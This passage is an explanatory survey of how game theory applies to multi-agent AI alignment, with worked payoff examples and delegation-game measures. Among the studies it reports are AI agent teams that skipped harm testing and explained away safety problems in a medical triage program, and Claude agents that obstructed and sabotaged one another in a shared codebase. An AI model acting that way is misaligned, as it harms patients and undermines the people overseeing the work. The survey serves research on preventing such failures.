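# Specifying multi-agent strategic problems in AI alignment

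## What a complete description of a strategic problem contains

A strategic problem is a situation in which the result of each agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Examples include two software agents negotiating a price for two companies and a self-driving car trying to merge ahead of a human driver. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, such problems arise whenever an AI system deals with anyone besides its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A specification of a strategic problem states the problem, and what counts as solving it, precisely enough for an engineer to build or check a system against the specification. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decision-makers, and from machine learning research on systems with several agents.

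### The one-agent case

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the standard description of a single-agent problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The best policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that this relies on the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that maximising one such sum can express any goal.

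*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best achievable value V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation gives 0.857 for the first cell. No policy can achieve higher values, and any policy that achieves these has solved the problem. Choosing the reward well is hard, and a careless choice produces behaviour nobody wanted, but once the designer has chosen the reward, it determines what counts as success.

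When there are two agents, the best action for one can depend on what the other does. A single agent has a list of values, one per action, and takes the action with the largest. With two agents, the list becomes a table with a cell for every pair of actions and two values in each cell, one for each agent, and in general no cell is best for both. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters each go after either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which takes one. If the second hunter's choice is fixed at stag, the first faces a one-agent choice between 4 for stag and 3 for hare. If it is fixed at hare, the values become 1 and 3. The first hunter's best action changes from stag to hare, although nothing about that hunter or the forest has changed.

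Engineers often treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply single-agent methods. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is valid only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. If they learn too, each agent's environment changes whenever the others update their policies.

### What the designer must now supply

Six things have to go into the description.

- Players: the decision-makers whose choices affect the outcome and who may respond to one another. Whatever does not choose belongs to the environment.
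- Strategies: the complete plans open to each player. An action is a single move, while a strategy fixes a move for everything the player might have observed by then. "Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move" is one strategy. A pure strategy prescribes definite moves, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure ones.
- Information: what each player knows when it chooses, about earlier moves, about the payoffs and about the other players.
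- Payoffs: for each player, a number for every outcome, higher for outcomes that the player prefers.
- A solution concept: a rule that picks out which combinations of strategies count as the prediction or recommendation.
- The designer's criterion: the standard by which whoever builds or regulates the system judges the outcome. It need not coincide with any player's payoff.

The first four items make up a game, though lists of them vary a little. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) uses a textbook list of players, actions, payoffs and information. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that players, strategies and payoffs already determine a normal-form game, in which everyone chooses once and at the same time, and adds information to cover private knowledge. The fifth item, a solution concept, is separate from the game, and predicting behaviour requires both.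 A game by itself records who can do what and who wants what, as Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) put it in *Game-to-Real Gap*.

Their paper also shows how much depends on the players sharing one description. Suppose two players each pick a number, x₁ and x₂. Player 1's cost is ½x₁² − x₁(0.99x₂ + 1), and player 2's is the mirror image. If both know this, each plays 100 in equilibrium, and player 1 expects a cost of −5,000, which is a gain. If player 2 instead believes that the final 1 in player 1's formula is 0.9, it plays about 95, the equilibrium choice in that slightly different game. Player 1 ends up about 493 worse off than it expected, even though its own model contains no error. With 0.999 in place of 0.99, the loss is nearly 50,000. Ferguson and colleagues prove that any disagreement between the players' models, however small, can cause an arbitrarily large loss in some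 game of this family. Many games are far less sensitive, and the paper also develops measures for identifying them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game in the subject has two players and two actions. For example, two companies' AI agents might use the same public server. Each can send requests at a modest rate (cooperate) or send as many as it can (defect). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

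| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases. Because it earns more whatever the column player does, it strictly dominates cooperating. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the column player. An action weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

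A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only one here. A player who switched alone from mutual defection would drop from 1 to 0, while a player who switched alone from mutual cooperation would rise from 3 to 4. Few games can be solved by dominance this easily, so the theory relies mostly on the equilibrium concept. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, though many have several.

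An equilibrium such as mutual defection need not be a good result. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, because it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. Social welfare functions score each outcome for the group. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs, which gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one side defects, and 2 for mutual defection. The egalitarian function takes the lowest payoff, which gives 3, 0 and 1. Both rank mutual cooperation first. Garrido-Merchán observes that a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium has therefore implicitly chosen the outcome with a total payoff of 2 over the one with a total of 6.

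The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but they disagree about the other two outcomes because each wants to be the only defector. Mixed-motive games fall between games of pure common interest, where whatever is good for one player is good for all, and games of pure conflict, such as chess.

A good agent defects in this game if it plays once, cares only about its own payoff and cannot influence the other player. If one company owns both agents and wants the largest total payoff, both should cooperate. Repetition can also make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that the other player cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation, and defecting from the start earns 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation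 does at least as well whenever δ is one third or more.

A complete description also specifies what the payoff numbers mean. If each player values the other's payoff at a fraction w of its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w, against 4 for defecting, and cooperating with a defector is worth 4w, against 1 + w for defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant action when w is above 1/3. A game theorist would correctly say that these players are in a different game, because payoffs should already include everything a player cares about. But an engineer still needs to find out which numbers the agents actually act on.

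In experiments with language models, payoffs alone did not determine what the models chose. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple games, 490 of them Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one scenario, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Each model played against itself. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, although the order of the payoffs was the same for both. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91% of the time on average. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that all six models it tested defected in one-shot dilemmas, and that cooperation rose when the rules around the same payoffs changed,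 for instance by letting players sign contracts.

The most likely explanation is that the stories introduce third parties, escalation and blame, which affect some models' choices but not others'. If so, the more cooperative models did not act on the payoffs the experimenters intended. Cobben and colleagues also had to choose their own criterion, and they scored equilibrium play and total welfare separately. Three welfare functions ranked the same outcome best in 90% of their scenarios and differed only in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way. In these small games, the choice among welfare functions therefore mattered much less than the choice between welfare and equilibrium.

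### "What is the question?"

Incomplete problem descriptions caused trouble early in research on multi-agent learning, in which several agents adapt to one another at once. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that the field pursued several aims without stating or distinguishing them, so nobody could compare results. Much of the work they reviewed proposed a learning rule and then proved that two copies of it converge to a Nash equilibrium in some class of games. They doubted that this convergence was worth pursuing for its own sake. *Artificial Intelligence* published the article with replies in 2007.

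In repeated play, an agent's moves earn it rewards and also teach the other agents how to respond. A standard borrowed from the one-agent case misses this second effect, as one of their examples shows. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Up gives the row player 1 against Left and 3 against Right, while Down gives 2 and 4, so Down strictly dominates. The column player does best with Left against Down and with Right against Up. A row player who keeps playing Down therefore soon faces Left and earns 2 a round. One who keeps playing Up, despite its being dominated, can lead the column player to switch to Right, and then earns 3 a round.

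A popular standard called no-regret has the same flaw. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action, with the other players' moves unchanged. A no-regret rule drives average regret down to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player would have earned exactly 1 more by defecting in any round where it cooperated. Two players who always cooperate therefore fail the test despite earning 3 each per round, while two who always defect pass it with 1 each. The calculation assumes that the other player would have kept cooperating even if the first had defected.

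Shoham and colleagues distinguished five agendas, each with its own standard of success. The table's last column applies each agenda to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Agenda | Aim | Standard of success | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Use learning rules to calculate properties of a game | The procedure finds the solution at tolerable cost | Find mutual defection |
| Descriptive | Model how people, animals or organisations learn among other learners | The model fits observed behaviour | Predict how often people cooperate |
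| Normative | Find which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another | No player gains by switching to another rule | Test a given pair of rules in the repeated game |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | Run one system through several separate controllers | Value of the joint policy, and the computing, communication and time it takes | Reward both agents with the total, and reach 6 |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | Design one agent that earns a high reward | Reward against a stated class of opponents | Cooperate with players who answer in kind, defect against those who never respond |

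Equilibrium between the learners is the goal only in the normative agenda. It hardly matters to a designer who controls every agent, because the agents cannot depart from their program.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, welcomed the exercise but objected to its framing. In robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents, sees part of a noisy field, and makes continuous choices ten times a second. Stone argued that although this is formally a game, writing it as one does little to help anyone build a team, because no known method comes near to computing an equilibrium at that scale. Stone also warned that designers had simplified radio-spectrum auctions until the theory applied, and bidders then exploited what the simplification had left out. The objection applies more to solution concepts than to the rest of the list. Stone's own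 research question for robot soccer is whether agents can learn to work together amid teammates and adversaries, in real time, with noise and limited communication. This question specifies the players, the information and the goal, but not the payoff table or the equilibrium.

*An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) ranks the agendas differently, putting description and prediction first, above all the question of when play will look like an equilibrium. It argues that the normative agenda begs the question by assuming that the learning rules start in equilibrium with one another, without explaining why they would. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) supports the descriptive agenda with laboratory evidence, reporting that surprisingly simple models without foresight predict human learning in some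 settings.

Fudenberg and Levine also pointed out that strategies and payoffs leave out who meets whom and what they see. If the same two players meet every round, each has reason to shape the other's future behaviour. If a large population pairs off at random and anonymously, a player will probably not meet the same opponent again for a long time, so they have almost nothing to gain from teaching an opponent, and short-sighted play is close to optimal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means defection, even though the same payoffs support lasting cooperation between two regular partners. Fudenberg and Levine still shared the worry about a "rush to equilibrium".

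*Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) still describes Nash equilibrium as a controversial target for learning agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues find that papers commonly present whole algorithms without making clear which part of the multi-agent problem they change. They propose splitting such systems into eight modules, including the reward model, the modelling of other agents and the evaluation criteria.

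### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out a research programme built around one aim, which was to learn how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a precisely defined central problem, so that "cooperative" would not blur into "beneficial" or "trustworthy", and they wanted to move attention away from pure conflict. By the paper's rough count, 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting-interest games, against 2% in economics. Yet of the 144 two-player, two-action games that can be distinguished by how each player ranks the four outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest.

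The programme covers both prescriptive agendas. Researchers taking the individual perspective study how one agent can do well among others through cooperation, and those taking the planner perspective study which rules and institutions would make a whole population better off. The paper names four capabilities to work on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making binding commitments, and building institutions. Each changes some part of the game. Understanding and communication change the information players have, and a commitment removes strategies a player could otherwise use.

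Payoffs are the exception, because Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' basic preferences as given. They leave to alignment research the "vertical" problem of making an agent want what its principal wants, while cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem among several principals whose wishes all count. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's training curriculum, adds a practical reason to concentrate on mixed motives, since companies already have commercial incentives to make agents work well together when their goals coincide.

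The 2020 paper calls the problem of improving joint welfare relatively well defined for any given set of agents. This is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome that leaves both players better off than mutual defection. When several outcomes improve on the present one but divide the gain differently, the designer needs a more specific criterion than "joint welfare" to choose among them.

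The following sections examine the components one at a time, starting with the payoffs and why agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still reach an outcome none of the principals wanted.

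## Why aligning each AI system does not settle the joint outcome

Suppose two companies each hand a task to an AI agent whose preferences exactly match the company's. Each agent is competent, in that it plays a best response to whatever the other does. The agents choose separately and cannot make binding agreements, and the game between them has a single Nash equilibrium, which both companies like less than some other available outcome. The agents will then play the equilibrium, and both companies will do worse than they could have, even though each agent is competent and aligned with its company.

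The Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section meets all of these conditions if the payoffs belong to the companies and the agents have adopted them faithfully. The companies would end up in mutual defection even if their own staff set the request rates, so delegating to machines does not cause the problem. One company cannot fix it alone, because it does even worse if only its own agent holds back.

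Aligning each AI system does not guarantee a good joint outcome, but one is still possible. Many games have a good equilibrium, and repetition or contracts can create one. Whether this happens depends on the game, and inspecting each agent separately will not reveal it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can satisfy a written specification perfectly and still take part in collective dynamics that cause harm.

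### The Traveler's Dilemma

The problem can persist even when the players' interests conflict less sharply than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents together provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality q is the lower of the two levels. Humanity, which is not a player, cares only about q. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus. The agent with the lower level gets a bonus of 4 and the other gets nothing, and if they tie, each gets 2.

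| Both agents choose | Each gets | An agent that drops one level gets | The other agent then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | – | – |

From (7,7), an agent that drops to 6 loses one unit of quality and gains two units of bonus. The other agent now gets 6, and its best response is to drop to 5, which gives it 9. The best response to 5 is 4, and so on down to 0. At (0,0) no lower level exists, and an agent that raises its level alone gets 0 instead of 2. At every other pair, at least one agent gains by moving, so (0,0) is the only equilibrium.

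The agents need not go through these steps in practice, because they can reason through them in advance. Level 7 is never a best response, whatever an agent believes about the other. Once both have ruled out 7, level 6 is never a best response either, and the reasoning continues until only 0 is left. The last step, between 1 and 0, is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff would also converge to (0,0).

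The paper gives two readings of the game. In one, each agent is almost perfectly aligned with humanity as a whole. In the other, each agent is perfectly aligned with its own group of people, and the two groups' interests conflict slightly. The second reading fits the argument above exactly.

"Almost perfectly" is generous for this table, since a bonus of 4 is large next to a quality range of 7. But the result does not depend on the range. An agent that drops one level from a tie loses 1 and gains half the bonus, so it benefits from undercutting whenever the bonus exceeds 2. With a bonus below 2, (7,7) would be an equilibrium. A small enough misalignment is therefore harmless, but how small it must be depends on the smallest reduction in quality an agent can make. If agents can reduce quality in finer steps, the misalignment has to be smaller.

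Game theorists know this game as the Traveler's Dilemma. Kaushik Basu introduced it in 1994 with a story, retold in *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014), about an airline that loses two identical suitcases. The airline asks each owner, separately, to write down a value between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower figure, adds $2 for whoever wrote it and deducts $2 from the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Theorists have devised stricter versions of Nash equilibrium to rule out implausible solutions, but this one satisfies all of them, according to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016).

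The same paper notes that people in experiments play differently from the equilibrium. *Games With Tolerant Players* (2017) reports that they cooperate less as the bonus rises, even though the equilibrium is the same for every bonus large enough to reward undercutting. Language models do not always play the equilibrium either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) used a short version with claims from 2 to 5, in which a GPT model made the lowest claim only 50% to 70% of the time. The paper explains that the model was trying to undercut its opponent successfully rather than following the equilibrium strategy. Training such a model to reason further ahead could make the joint result worse.

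### Delegation games and four measures

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a general model of such cases. In a delegation game, every principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The game is a triple D = (S, u, û), where S is the set of strategy combinations open to the agents, u gives each agent's payoff for each combination, and û gives each principal's payoff. Welfare is the average payoff, written w for the agents and ŵ for the principals.

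In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, along the beachfront. A car gets a payoff of 6 for A and 2 for B. If both take the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers value the routes differently.

| Routes (car 1, car 2) | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
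| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Route A is dominant for each car, since it gives a payoff of 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes A, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes B. Both cars therefore take A and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if one took A and the other took B. If the passengers' payoffs were the same as the cars', this would be another case of loyal, competent agents producing a poor joint result. Neither car would agree to take B every time, but tossing a coin to decide which one takes A would give each an expected payoff of 4.

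Comparing two players' payoffs requires a common scale, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten or adding a constant to them leaves the player's preferences unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a typical value from each player's payoffs and then divide the results by their overall size, mᵢ for agent i and m̂ᵢ for its principal. In their experiments, the typical value is the average over all outcomes, and the size is the Euclidean length of the list of payoffs (the square root of the sum of their squares). Below, vᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the normalised payoffs of agent i and its principal, and ‖·‖ is the same measure of size.

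- Individual alignment, IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖. It is 1 if agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.
- Individual capability, ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ. With the other agents' strategies fixed, an agent has a worst and a best available payoff, and ICᵢ is the fraction of the distance between them that it covers. A best response scores 1.
- Collective alignment, CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ)‖μ − vᵢ‖. Here μ = Σᵢmᵢvᵢ/Σⱼmⱼ represents the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total. The score is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences.
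- Collective capability, CC. Let w⋆ be the highest attainable welfare, w₀ the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium, and w_ε the worst welfare when each agent may fall short of a best response by its εᵢ. The agents have CC = δ if they achieve at least w_ε + δ(w⋆ − w₀). For agents that respond perfectly, this is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that they are sure to close.

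When two agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their collective capability is 1, even though each makes its worst response to the other's move. The measures of individual and collective capability are therefore compatible only if individual capability describes how an agent plays when it acts alone. Sourbut and colleagues do need to observe agents acting both alone and together to estimate these measures.

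The four measures are provably independent. If any three are held fixed, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. So a developer who has shown that every agent has an individual alignment of 1 has learned nothing about the other three measures.

### How much the principals can lose

For any fraction below 100%, Sourbut and colleagues construct a Prisoner's Dilemma in which IA and IC are 1 for both agents, yet the principals lose that fraction of their possible welfare range in the only equilibrium. In one such game, each player gets 0.95 if both cooperate and 0.05 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both players defect in equilibrium, so average welfare is 0.05 instead of 0.95, a loss of 90% of the range.

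A second lemma adds near-perfect collective alignment (CA) and uses the Traveler's Dilemma. The table applies the Euclidean version of CA to Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, with the bonus kept at 4.

| Quality levels | Collective alignment | Welfare range lost at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 97% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

As the number of levels grows, the players agree about almost every comparison between outcomes but still lose almost everything, because their only disagreement, about who should be one step lower, determines what they do.

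The main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' loss in any delegation game:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

The left side is the best average payoff the principals could have had minus the one they get. On the right, the first term covers agents whose goals differ from their principals', where n is the number of principals and K is a constant that depends on how one measures size. The square bracket covers the agents' individual mistakes and their failure to cooperate, and r* converts the agents' payoff units into the principals'. The remainder R depends on calibration, the paper's term for whether the agents collectively give each principal the same weight as the welfare measure does.

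In the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma, with loyal and competent agents that do not cooperate, every term in the limit is zero except (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) = 3 − 1 = 2, and the actual loss is also 2. For the two cars and their passengers, if both cars take A, the limit is about 3.67 and the actual loss is 2.5. Individual misalignment contributes 2.33 of the 3.67, and failed cooperation and poor calibration contribute 0.67 each. Most of the misalignment comes from car 1, which prefers the autobahn while its passenger would rather drive along the beach. If both cars had their passengers' preferences, B for car 1 and A for car 2 would never do worse than the alternative, and together these choices give the best outcome in the table. Aligning each car would therefore solve most of the problem in this example.

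Sourbut (2024) writes in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games* that the team expected perfect alignment and perfect cooperation to guarantee the best outcome, but could prove only that the outcome would be Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no principal could be made better off without making another worse off. For example, if two tribes' agents share a mammoth so that one tribe gets a single steak and the other gets the rest, the agents may still have cooperated, because both tribes can be better off than if they had gathered fruit. A designer who wants to count both tribes equally also needs calibration to rule out such a split.

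Small mistakes can also do much more harm than in a one-agent problem. Sourbut and colleagues show that for any size of error, however small, there is a game whose equilibrium is ideal but in which agents making errors of that size can end up close to the worst possible welfare.

The researchers tested these relationships on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, they held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth from 0 to 1, generating 25 games of about ten outcomes at each step. Average principal welfare rose with every measure, and the two kinds of alignment mattered more than the two kinds of capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this difference to the ease of coordinating in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, but the theoretical limits became looser in larger games. Simulating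 a further 100,000 games confirmed that uneven calibration alone can reduce the principals' welfare. In games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes, alignment was far easier to estimate from samples of play than capability was.

These results check and illustrate the theory, but they give little idea of how often real deployments go wrong. No actual AI agents took part, and random payoffs seldom have the structure of a Traveler's Dilemma, where a small disagreement lies on the path that competent players follow.

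### Giving every agent the same objective

One reply is that the agents should all pursue the same objective, such as the good of everyone affected. If their objectives are exactly the same, no agent can gain at another's expense. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents that care only about q have no reason to undercut each other. Every pair of equal levels becomes an equilibrium, including (0,0), but choosing level 7 never gives a worse result than choosing any other level, so competent agents would choose it.

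This solves the problem when one organisation controls all the agents. With several principals, it drops the assumption that each agent serves its own principal, and a company that adopts it while its rival does not becomes the lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The objectives must also match very closely, as the bonus of 4 in a range of 1,000 shows.

Even agents with identical objectives can miss the best joint outcome. Sourbut's mammoth hunt is a version of the stag hunt in which two groups share all their food. If both hunt they score 10, if both gather fruit they score 2, and if they split up they score 1. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to gather. A group does better by hunting if it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to hunt, and by gathering if it thinks the chance is lower. So if each is more than 90% sure the other will gather, both will gather,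 even though they agree that hunting together is best.

Experiments with language models also suggest that aligning each agent does not settle the joint outcome. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for a limited supply of computing power. Prompts that put system rules above the agent's own task, or merged the two objectives, made the system more efficient than prompts that put the task first, but they did not eliminate overuse. However, a prompt that states an objective does not guarantee that a model adopts it.

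*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed conflicts between the agents' goals. Anthropic models built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was built either by a single agent or by a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test set costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

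The teams had lower safety scores but also lower costs, a different trade-off from the one the same model made alone, and nobody had asked for the change. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program for harm, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they noticed outside their own module. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with one agent assigned to enforce it and permitted to change any file. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, the teams lacked collective capability, which a common objective does not supply.

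*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 consultancy and software tasks, teams of AI agents did better on business goals and worse on ethical ones than individual agents did. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated populations of agents built on nine language models and found that a tendency to follow the majority could lock a population into a position its members did not favour individually.

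Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews several of these studies and concludes that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. Großmann also notes that the studies define alignment differently and that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned. In the conformity study, for example, an agent counts as aligned if it keeps to its own default opinion. The experiments therefore show that the effects of ordinary safety training do not reliably carry over to groups. The stronger claim, that even perfect individual alignment would not be enough, rests on the game-theoretic examples. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may also lack the corrigibility, or openness to correction, of its members.

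### Does the choice of normalisation matter?

The measures of alignment depend on how payoffs are normalised, which Sourbut acknowledges is a design choice. With Euclidean length, the collective alignment of the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.11. If one instead subtracts the midpoint of each player's payoffs and measures size by the largest absolute value, it is 0. The cars' collective alignment is 0.35 by the first method and 0.33 by the second. A regulator who required a score of at least 0.9 would therefore also have to specify the method.

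Sourbut and colleagues narrow the choice by listing properties that a good measure should have, such as giving an individual score of 0 only to players with opposite preferences. The largest-value method fails this test, and they use it only to keep the arithmetic of the car example simple. Many methods still pass. A designer must also decide how much weight to give each outcome. Sourbut and colleagues recommend giving some weight to every outcome, including those that competent agents would never reach, because they want to measure agreement separately from behaviour. The Traveler's Dilemma can therefore score 0.99, since nearly all the weight falls on comparisons that do not affect what the agents do.

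The objection does not affect the central claim. The Prisoner's Dilemma proof relies only on the fact that an individual alignment of 1 means identical preferences, which holds under every permitted method. The choice of method affects what intermediate scores mean, and therefore how useful they are for comparing real systems.

### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures the conflict between players in another way. It adds α times the original total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest original total becomes a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A level of 0 means that such an outcome is already an equilibrium, and an infinite level means that no α, however large, would make one an equilibrium.

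In the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 4, an agent at (7,7) gets 9 + 18α by staying and 10 + 16α by dropping to 6, so staying is at least as good once α reaches ½. The number of quality levels does not affect this calculation, so the selfishness level stays at ½ as that number changes, while collective alignment rises from 0.29 to 0.99. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has a selfishness level of ½, since cooperating gives 3 + 6α and defecting gives 4 + 4α. This matches the earlier result that a player cooperates once it values the other's payoff at a third of its own, because at α = ½ a player weights its own payoff by 1.5 and the other's by 0.5.

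The selfishness level is the better guide to whether agents will abandon a good outcome, because it measures the temptation to leave that outcome, whereas collective alignment averages over the whole payoff table. It also rises with the bonus, as uncooperative play does in the experiments on people. Normalisation affects it less, because multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. But it adds the players' payoffs together, so it still requires a common unit for them.

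The selfishness level is limited because it depends only on whether a good equilibrium exists. The mammoth hunt has a selfishness level of 0, although both groups may end up gathering fruit. In the Traveler's Dilemma, (0,0) remains an equilibrium however large α becomes, because an agent that raises its level alone gives up its own bonus without increasing the total. Neither measure therefore lets a designer predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, and collective capability reflects it only after the fact.

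*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population have incompatible goals in a given area, weighted by how much each cares. In an example with goals and weights chosen for illustration, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system score 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the system encourages impulse purchases. The score can show where conflicts of interest lie in a large mixed population, but it leaves out strategy, so two populations with the same score may play very different games.

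All three approaches start from a fixed list of players, and Sourbut and colleagues also assume one agent per principal. The nine-agent sepsis team had a single task and set of goals, so the designer has to decide whether to model it as one player or nine before calculating any of these scores.

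## Who counts as a player

Game theory takes the list of players as given. For people and companies the list is usually obvious, but a designer working with software has to choose it. One model can run as thousands of instances at once, an instance can start sub-agents and delegate work to them, and a group of instances can behave so consistently that it is easier to predict as a single player.

The choice of who counts as a player changes the solution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each maximise their own payoff earn a total of 2, while a single player who chooses both actions to maximise the total earns 6.

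Two instances are not one player just because they run on the same model. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents in a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to sabotage. Großmann cites a study in which changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions, even though the models and prompts stayed the same. Whoever designs the rules also has to deal with the opposite problem, that one participant can pose as many.

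In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group is a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour.

### Causal games and agents

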